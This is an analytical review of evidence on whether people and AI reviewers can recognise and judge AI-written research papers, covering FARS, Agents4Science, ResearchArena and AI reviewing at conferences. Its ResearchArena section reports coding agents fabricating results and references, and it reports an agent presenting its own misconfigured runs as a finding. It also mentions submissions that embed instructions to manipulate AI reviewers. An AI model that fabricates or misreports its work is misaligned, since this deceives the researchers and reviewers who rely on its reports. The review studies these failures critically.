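In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists can recognise AI-written research proposals. For each of eight projects devised by specialists, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page proposal, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. All 32 proposals followed one template, and ChatGPT corrected the humans' spelling and grammar so that typos would not give them away. Four faculty members and senior postdocs, all co-authors of the study, judged the proposals without knowing who had written which.

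Reviewers identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. Three quarters of the proposals were AI-written, so answering "AI" every time would have been right 75% of the time, compared with about 77% for the reviewers. The likelihood ratio is more informative. Reviewers were 2.8 times as likely to answer "AI" for an AI-written proposal as for a human-written one (79% divided by 28%). If agents wrote one in ten of a journal's submissions, a paper that an equally accurate reviewer labeled "AI" would have a 24% chance of being an agent's work.

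The reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or set round-number deadlines. They took insider jargon and references to particular papers as signs of a human writer. But they often disagreed about what the same feature meant, and one answered "AI" only because they had already answered "human" twice.

In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) obtained a better result from a single reader. They used a standard scheme for analysing the introductions of research articles, which usually establish a topic, point out a gap in earlier work and present the new study as filling it. Language models seldom skip any of these steps, while human authors quite often do. A student from outside the project learned the scheme and received a summary of how the models' introductions differed from human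 ones. The student then read 120 introductions one at a time, 60 from published linguistics articles and 60 that Claude had written for the same articles, and classified 108 correctly. The student cited the argument's structure as a reason for 118 of the judgments and the writing style for only 15.

Claude wrote 30 introductions from a prompt that explained the scheme and 30 without the explanation. The student identified all 30 of the first group and 24 of the second. The explanation had made Claude follow the standard order more rigidly.

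Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies on recognising AI-generated text, images and voices, and 17 of them include explicit doubts that people can do better than chance. Two of the 30 used tasks fairly close to peer review. In one, 20 surgeons correctly judged whether full-length manuscripts were written by AI or a human 54% of the time. In the other, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

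The results probably differ mainly because some readers had much more help. Sadallah's student knew which patterns to look for, and the researchers had found those patterns in the same collection of articles. The physicists saw four plans for every project, three of them from models given the same prompt, so they could notice what those three had in common. Even a warning may matter. In one small study that Ramos includes, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned. A journal reviewer usually sees one paper on a topic and has nothing to compare it with, and nobody asks who wrote it.

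The texts were also easier to identify as an agent's work than they might be in practice. Mid-2025 models wrote the proposals in a single attempt, and nobody edited them. An author who wanted to hide an agent's work could rewrite the parts that looked suspicious.

Ramos's method makes people look somewhat worse at recognising AI-written text than they are. It calculates each study's uncertainty from the number of judges, not from how many texts each one judged. Two raters who recognised AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time therefore do not count as clearly better than chance. But average accuracy across the studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts was only 58%, so it seems safe to conclude that an untrained reader cannot be relied on.

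Recognising the author also barely changed the physicists' opinion of the work. On a five-point scale, they gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but the weakest human plans brought the average down. The study did not carry out the plans, so it is unknown whether they deserved nearly equal ratings.

### Complex prose as a sign of quality

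Readers have traditionally taken clean writing as a sign of careful research, though writing that looks too clean may suggest an AI author. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether clean writing is still a sign of careful research. They analysed 2.1 million preprints from arXiv and two other servers, and used word frequencies in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used a language model. They scored each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

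More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Ginsparg, a co-author of the study, had described this inversion to Singh as a possibility. Complex prose would then have a likelihood ratio above 1 for the first group and below 1 for the second, so a reader would need to know which group a paper belonged to before using it as evidence. The recognition studies show that most readers can't tell whether a paper was written with a language model.

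Publication is a weak measure of quality because it is itself an endorsement, and preprints from early 2024 had only a few months to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication, and found the same reversal. They could not establish what caused it. Authors who rely on language models may differ from other authors, and the detector misses heavily edited text. The data also end before agents could write whole papers of reasonable quality.

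The ICLR result is mildly reassuring. The AI-assisted papers with the most complex writing received lower scores, which suggests that elaborate prose did not fool the reviewers. People who skim a paper and judge it by how it reads are more likely to be fooled.

An AI-like style alone is a weak predictor of whether a paper will be accepted. *MELD* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated text, sorted ICLR papers into ten groups by how AI-like their abstracts were. Acceptance rates were about the same in nine of the groups and slightly lower in the most AI-like one. In 2025, that group's rate was 39%, compared with about 43% for the others.

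### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The best-known case of an agent's paper passing human review comes from The AI Scientist, a research agent for machine learning. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues describe submitting three of the agent's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The organisers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

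One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. The other two papers did not reach the threshold. The team withdrew all three, as planned, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful one.

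No human changed the papers, but the developers picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with many others and at a higher total cost. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether the system wrote the papers, but it doesn't help a reader who faces the unfiltered output, where a smaller share of the work is presumably sound.

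The workshop also accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would get in. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider said a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

A high acceptance rate also limits how strongly acceptance can indicate that a paper is sound. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so even if it had accepted every sound paper, the share of sound papers would be only 1.43 times (1/0.7) as high among accepted papers as among submissions. If 30% of submissions were sound, at most 43% of accepted papers would be. The main conference accepted 32% of submissions, so with the same base rate, up to 94% of its accepted papers could be sound.

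The developers judged the successful paper more harshly than the workshop's reviewers did. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), they gave it 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper and 4 as a conference paper, and criticised its citations, imprecise descriptions and overconfident interpretation. They had the code as well as the manuscript, which may have made some faults easier to see.

Lu and colleagues call the acceptance a milestone in their *Nature* article, but write that the system cannot yet meet the standards of leading conferences, or even consistently meet those of workshops. They list faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among its common failures, and expect later versions to improve as the underlying models do. The experiment shows that an agent's paper can pass a lenient review, but three papers are too few to estimate how often reviewers would approve an unsound one.

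### How often reviewers disagree about ordinary papers

A different set of reviewers might have rejected the successful paper or accepted one of the others. NeurIPS has twice measured how much the choice of reviewers matters by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examined the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the second and compared the two.

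| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, a committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the other committee had accepted and 14.9% of those it had rejected, a likelihood ratio of 3.3. One committee's acceptance is therefore useful but not strong evidence that a second committee would approve a paper. It may be better evidence of the paper's underlying merit, because the second committee also makes mistakes, which reduce the agreement between them.

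Stricter standards would not have made the two committees agree more. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that each committee wanted to highlight in talks, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

Many of these disagreements were probably about importance or taste. The organisers eventually rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers for what they considered a fatal flaw. Still, a full committee had mistakenly approved each of those four.

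Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also followed the papers for seven years and found no significant correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones, though correlations are harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. They also warn that reviewers can be consistent without being correct, since two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly.

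Part of the disagreement arises because reviewers notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the 2021 reviews into individual claims and estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. Most of the issues (81%) were mentioned by only one reviewer. If each reviewer had a 6% chance of noticing a flaw, three independent reviewers would all miss it 83% of the time. Serious flaws are presumably easier to notice than the average issue, so reviewers probably miss them less often. Still, a reviewer's failure to mention a flaw is weak evidence that the paper doesn't have it.

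Reviewers also object to things that are not wrong. Liu, Guo and colleagues used a language model to check reviewers' concrete criticisms against the papers, and found that the paper clearly refuted 18% of them. This figure may be too high, because they used the final versions of the papers, and some authors had probably added material in response to the reviews.

Other fields and conferences have similar problems. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which journals received papers they had already published. Three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly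 citing serious flaws in method.

### FARS and its 282 reviews

The FARS experiment avoids two of the limits of the workshop test. Its developers published all 166 papers the system completed, including the failures, and reviewers could open the artifacts behind each one. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written every paper.

Tang and colleagues chose 88 reviewers from 583 applicants. Most were doctoral students, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Of the 88, 55 submitted a total of 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. The instructions were not to penalise short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution. Reviewers also had to check each manuscript's claims against its artifacts and flag problems such as invented citations, fabricated results and methods that did not match the code.

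Reviewers rated each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average was 3.17, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10. An AI reviewer's average was 5.00.

| Rating | Reviews | Reviews that flagged an integrity problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 (8.2%) | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 (42.9%) | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 (31.2%) | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 (17.7%) | 2.0% |

Reviewers scored the papers higher on presentation (an average of 2.46 on a four-point scale) than on soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). Overall ratings correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74) and least with presentation (0.45), so good writing did little to raise a weak paper's rating. Even the 50 reviews that gave a 6 all criticized the experiments. A typical complaint was that the agent had tested its idea on too few datasets.

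The system worked alone, and sixteen of its papers, or 11% of those reviewed, had an average rating of 6. But fourteen of the sixteen had only one reviewer.

| | One reviewer | Two or three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 45 | 95 |
| Reviews | 45 | 237 |
| Reviews that gave a 6 | 14 (31%) | 36 (15%) |
| Papers with an average of 6 | 14 (31%) | 2 (2%) |

Because nobody gave more than a 6, a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, which was much more likely with one reviewer than with three. Of the 36 sixes on papers with more than one reviewer, at most six went to the two papers that received only sixes. The others, at least 30, went to papers that another reviewer rated below the acceptance mark. If the 36 sixes had been distributed among these papers at random, one or two papers would have received only sixes, and two did. A single approval was therefore very weak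 evidence that the other reviewers would approve too.

Unanimity is a strict test, however. Tang and colleagues highlight three papers with ratings of 6, 6 and 4, which a conference might well have accepted after discussion. The ratings also agreed a little more than they would have by chance. The gap between a paper's highest and lowest rating averaged 2.0 points, compared with about 2.3 if all the ratings were shuffled randomly among the papers. Reviewers might have agreed more if some of the papers had been excellent, because papers of similar quality are hard to rank.

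Reviewers were also less confident when they approved a paper. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 4.30 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6. This may be because one serious fault is enough to reject a paper, while approving it requires the reviewer to believe it has none. Another possible explanation is that reviewers who understood a paper poorly missed its faults and gave it a 6. Either way, a confident rejection deserves more weight than a hesitant approval, which fits what Cortes and Lawrence found at NeurIPS.

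Access to the artifacts let reviewers catch errors that a manuscript-only review would miss. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. Sixteen reviews formally reported fabricated results, and twenty reported methods or baselines that did not exist or did not match the code. Reviewers who mentioned a fabricated result usually went on to flag it, in 16 of 21 cases. This doesn't establish Tang and colleagues' conclusion that such failures are "reliably caught", because nobody knows how many fabricated results all the reviewers missed. A test with planted errors could measure that.

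Artifact-aware reviewers seem to miss a good deal. The 39 flagged papers received 47 flags in total, so at least 31 were flagged by only one person, although for some that person was the only reviewer. One of the three highlighted papers, on a method for speeding up language models, received scores of 6, 6 and 4. Only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its artifacts, though all three could have opened the same files.

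The reviewers' errors may not have been independent either. Reviewers reported using a language model in 210 of the 282 reviews, mostly to polish the text or summarise. If several reviewers relied on similar summaries of a paper, they could all have overlooked the same problem.

Volunteers picked papers that matched their interests, with at most three reviewers per paper, and nobody picked 26 of the 166. The reviewed papers are therefore not a random sample, and the average rating for all 166 could be higher or lower than 3.17. At least two of the reviewers were also on the team that built FARS.

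Self-selection might help explain why sole reviewers gave a 6 twice as often as the others. Fourteen of the 45 papers with one reviewer received a 6, compared with about seven if sole reviewers had given 6s at the others' rate. Some of these papers may have attracted only the one person who found the topic exciting. A few generous reviewers may also account for much of the difference, since each volunteer was asked to take five to ten papers, or the papers may have been better. Random assignment would have ruled out self-selection. To test the other two explanations, Tang and colleagues could have sought a second review for just the fourteen papers that a sole reviewer had approved.

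## AI reviewers judging papers written by agents

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where AI systems were both the lead authors and the first reviewers. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

The conference received 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored every paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went on to a human expert, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

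They therefore rejected 31 (39%) of the papers that the AI panel had let through. They don't report how many of these rejections were due to the human reviews, but the experts seem to have scored the papers lower than the AI panel did. Gemini's scores for the 79 papers differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average. The highest possible score is 6, so if Gemini nearly always gave the higher score, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, well below the 4.0 that a paper needed to reach them.

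Some of this gap would have appeared with any first reviewers. Papers scored too high by chance are over-represented above a cut-off, so a second reviewer will usually score them lower. But Gemini also gave higher scores overall, averaging 4.23, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5. Because the organisers averaged the raw scores, a paper could advance with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the paper's human reviewer suspected unfinished experiments or cherry-picked results. GPT-5's and Claude's scores were much closer to the experts', differing by 0.91 and 1.09 on average.

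Other models vary just as widely. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of ICLR papers for enthusiastic phrases such as "highly recommend". These appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. A reader told that an AI reviewer recommended a paper therefore needs to know which model wrote the review.

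No human reviewed the 174 papers below the cut-off at Agents4Science, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI panel rejected. The organisers could have estimated the number by sending a random sample of those papers to experts.

A program also searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 56% of submissions. Another program found two papers containing instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. *BadScientist* (2025) showed that convincing but unsound papers can fool AI reviewers.

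### ResearchArena's manuscript-only reviewer

In the ResearchArena experiment, Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 papers, three per agent on each of 13 topics in computer science. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The researchers judged the papers in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI tool, scored only the manuscripts. Then AI reviewers with access to the artifacts scored the papers. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper, its artifacts and its AI reviews.

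In the test on 200 papers from ICLR 2025, the manuscript-only reviewer accepted 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. For 1,000 submissions at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 32%, the results would look like this:

| | AI reviewer accepts | AI reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 320 papers that the conference accepted | 243 | 77 |
| 680 papers that the conference rejected | 354 | 326 |
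| Share that the conference accepted | 41% | 19% |

When the AI reviewer rejects a paper, the chance that the conference accepted it falls from 32% to 19%, so a rejection is a little more informative than an approval.

The tool does not give a verdict, so these rates depend partly on the judgment of Zhang and colleagues, who read each review and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. The tool's numerical scores don't depend on that judgment, but they hardly separate the two groups either. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 out of 10 and rejected ones 5.34. If the scores follow a bell curve, they vary so widely that an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points between the groups, but the conference used those scores to make its decisions, so the comparison favours people.

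The tool gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for a typical ICLR submission. But the tool barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones, so its scores can't show that the two sets of papers are equally good. Its verdicts were also less favorable to Claude Code. By the researchers' reading, it accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the human papers that the conference had rejected.

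### Reviews with access to the artifacts

For the artifact-aware reviews, all three agents reviewed all 117 papers, so one of each paper's three reviewers was the agent that had written it. The reviewers could read the code, logs and results but not change them, and they looked up references online.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
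| Average score with the artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The first two rows are AI reviewers' scores, and the other three are rates the researchers measured by hand. A paper counted as not matching its artifacts if it reported numbers that differed from the output files, or described methods or settings that differed from the code. Kimi Code invented some results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Claude Code sometimes made up results after an experiment failed. The rates for references may overstate dishonesty, because they include real papers with incorrect bibliographic details.

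An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about half a point higher than Codex's, although Claude Code's papers were about six times as likely not to match their artifacts. The lead almost disappeared when the reviewer also had the artifacts, as one would expect if the fabrication could not be seen from the manuscripts alone.

However, the two rounds differed in their AI systems and instructions as well as in access to the artifacts, and the second group of agents may simply have been harsher. Zhang and colleagues could have separated these effects by having the same agents review each paper with and without its artifacts.

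The comparison between topics partly supports the idea that the artifacts mattered. The manuscript-only reviewer gave Codex and Kimi Code higher scores on topics that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than on topics that don't. The artifact-aware reviewers gave all three agents lower scores on the topics that need them, although for Codex the difference was only 0.03 points. Experiments on graphics processors are harder to run, so more of them are left incomplete, but agents can still write polished papers about them.

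A paper can match its artifacts and still be unsound. Codex was the most honest of the three agents, but 41% of its papers had too few experiments to support much of a conclusion. Codex described many of them as pilot studies. A reader who checked only whether the numbers matched the files would approve most of these papers.

After inspecting all 117 papers, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none was good enough for a leading conference and that even the artifact-aware reviewers had been too generous. This judgment was not blind, because the inspectors knew that agents had written the papers and read the AI reviews before inspecting them. Their findings on fabrication are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a number in a paper matches the one in a file.

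Newer models may fabricate less, but they still produce weak research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, challenged recent agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. According to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Epoch AI also tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard the group expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

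In an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped their output length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The numbers in a paper on this experiment could match the logs, so an artifact-aware reviewer would need to notice the empty answers and work out their cause, as well as compare figures.

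### More informative scores

At least one AI reviewer has done better than the Stanford tool. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a commercial reviewer called AIPR on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. AIPR scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for the Stanford tool. Georgantas works for AIPR's maker, but registered the hypotheses and the main measure before comparing any score with a decision.

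Half of the 300 papers were rejections. Georgantas sorted them all into five bands by score, and the counts in the top and bottom bands give the following likelihood ratios:

| | Accepted papers in this band | Rejected papers in this band | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 69 of 150 (46%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 4.6 |
| Lowest scores | 6 of 150 (4%) | 53 of 150 (35%) | 0.11 |

ICLR 2026 accepted about 27% of submissions. A score in the top band would raise a paper's chance of acceptance to about 63%, and a score in the bottom band would lower it to about 4%. These numbers are consistent with Georgantas's recommendation to use the tool only for flagging weak papers.

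The sample probably makes AIPR look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. The conference had chosen a third of the sample's accepted papers for talks, a far higher share than among all accepted papers, and these should be the easiest to tell from rejected ones.

Most of AIPR's accuracy came from the underlying model. On a subset of 100 papers, GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 80% of the time, compared with 87% for the full system on the same model. This difference could be due to chance. The full system's scores were more consistent, typically varying by 0.7 points out of 100 between runs on the same paper, compared with 2.8 for the simple prompt.

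Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, obtained similar results by counting comments. They assumed that an AI reviewer should find more problems in a worse paper, and compared papers at opposite extremes of citations, awards or reviewers' scores. The best combination of system and model made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. Extreme pairs are easier to judge than typical ones. Nguyen and colleagues also run the system that performed best.

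Neither study shows that AI reviewers can judge agents' papers equally well. Both used conference submissions, most of which people presumably wrote, and measured success against human judgments of those submissions. A tool that perfectly predicted a conference's decisions would approve every fabricated result that the conference's reviewers had missed. Such results may be rare in human submissions, but in ResearchArena almost a third of Claude Code's papers did not match their artifacts.

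### Repeated criticisms and shared blind spots

AI reviews are cheap, so a conference that doesn't trust one AI reviewer could use ten. How much this helps depends on how independent the reviewers' errors are.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from AI reviewers that ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could open a paper's code if its authors had submitted any.

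Kim and colleagues then paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and used a fourth model to judge which pairs made the same point. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

The 21% match rate among AI reviews is close to what identical reviews would produce. The AI reviews contained about four criticisms on average, and if two reviewers each make the same four criticisms, only four of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. Human reviews contained about nine, so two identical ones would match on only 11% of pairs. The sevenfold difference between AI and human reviewers is therefore partly due to length. The instructions may also have contributed, because they limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms each, and people under the same limit might agree more often too.

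The AI reviewers did not simply duplicate each other, however. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and three together raised 46%. (One criticism can match several in another review, so the share of matching pairs can be high even if some criticisms match nothing.)

The formula for how many independent voters a crowd is worth requires the correlation between reviewers' errors. Neither the overlap of 0.21 nor the correlation of 0.48 between the AI reviewers' scores at Agents4Science measures this. The overlap increases when two reviewers point out the same real flaw, although neither has made an error. If both overlook a fabricated number, they have made the same error, but the overlap doesn't increase because neither wrote anything about it. Good reviewers' scores should be correlated even without shared errors if some papers are better than others.

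Planted errors are a better test. Nguyen and colleagues inserted mistakes such as wrong equations, false claims, faulty reasoning and badly designed experiments into papers from eight fields, then ran the same review system on six models. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors and the worst 33.0%. All six missed the same 16.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, that share would have been less than 1%.

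The models may have missed some of the same errors because those errors are hard for anyone to find, human or AI. Still, if an author or conference used all six models and found no problem, that would be much less reassuring than six independent checks. Using several models did help, since the other five together caught about 40% of the errors that the best one missed.

### What AI reviewers add to human ones

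Kim and colleagues' results are also some of the best evidence in favour of AI reviewers. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were points that no human reviewer of the paper had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made. The new points were somewhat less likely to be highly significant, but an editor who added an AI review to the human ones would usually get a correct criticism that the human reviewers had missed.

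The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more important. The share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported was 60% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers' common failings included not knowing a subfield's conventions and losing track of details in long papers. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

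AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviewing on 22,977 papers. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all of the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. It examined each paper in stages, running code to check the mathematics and searching the literature, and then criticised and revised its draft review.

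Authors and committee members could fill in a survey about the reviews, and the organisers received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% considered the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

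This preference is itself an endorsement, so it raises the same questions as upvotes. Respondents knew which reviews came from an AI system, and they chose whether to take part. Authors gave 575 responses about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors were also more favourable than committee members, perhaps partly because only the human reviews carried scores that could get their paper rejected. An author may welcome a long list of suggestions without being able to tell which ones are right.

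The committee members' answers suggest that the AI reviews had a limited effect on decisions. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The AI reviews may have mostly confirmed what committee members already thought, or some members may have paid little attention to them.

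Biswas and colleagues also planted weaknesses in published papers and found that their system caught substantially more of them than the same kind of model did with a simple prompt. This test gives better evidence than the survey did that the system can find real problems, because the researchers knew where the problems were.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI's own work?

If AI reviewers preferred papers written by AI, their approval would be even less informative about agents' papers than about human ones. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for this preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews people had written with AI help.

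At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The larger increase for AI-assisted papers came from leniency towards weak papers of every kind, which were more common among AI-assisted papers, rather than from a preference for AI-assisted papers.

For readers who want to avoid unsound papers, this leniency may be as harmful as favouritism, because it makes bad papers more likely to be approved. Sharma and colleagues also generated reviews entirely with AI, and the ratings were too similar to distinguish good papers from bad ones. People who used AI to help with a review were much less lenient than AI alone.

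That last result is consistent with AIPR's success. AIPR's scores were bunched together too, with the middle three bands all between 64 and 71 out of 100, but they were informative because Georgantas compared papers with each other. Someone who saw a single score of 71 and read it as a school grade would not realise that it was above average.

Other studies disagree about whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers rated AI-written papers higher than human-written ones, and Hazra and colleagues, who found that decisions on scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had written them. Differences in how each study's AI-written texts were worded might explain some of the inconsistency, since *Style over Substance?* (2026) shows that rewriting a paper can change the outcome of an AI review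 even when the research stays the same.

A model's preference for its own output is a narrower problem that may persist as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the preference and could increase it.

Such a preference would matter if a research agent chose between its own work and someone else's, or if it reviewed its own papers, as each agent did in ResearchArena. The developers of The AI Scientist picked its most promising outputs by hand, and an agent that did this instead might keep a paper that a human would have discarded.

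## Human ratings of AI-written Community Notes

AI systems write many of the fact-checks on the social network X, but only people decide which ones readers see. A Community Note is a short correction, usually with links to sources, that appears under a misleading post. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, developers have also been able to add AI writers, whose notes go into the same pool. An AI writer searches for evidence, weighs the sources, decides whether a post needs correcting and drafts the text. Each note is a very small piece of research, and Community Notes is the largest working example of a human crowd vetting such work.

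### How X scores a note

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could push through any note it liked. X uses bridging instead, which means counting approval for more when it comes from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring model (Birdwatch was the programme's first name). It predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 0 means not helpful and 1 means helpful:

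predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, which is higher for notes that people like more than the other terms would predict.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction if both lean the same way and lowers it if they lean in opposite directions.

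A program finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far. It uses no information about anyone's politics, but the raters' viewpoint factors closely match the left–right divide. The note's intercept is its score. In the original version, X showed a note if its score was at least 0.40 and marked it as not helpful if its score was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between kept the label "needs more ratings", and ordinary readers never saw them.

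In this invented example, the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and viewpoint factors are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Two notes receive 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 3 of 20 (15%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| All raters who find it helpful | 79% | 65% |
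| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.40 | 0 |
| Note's intercept | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Outcome | Not shown | Shown |

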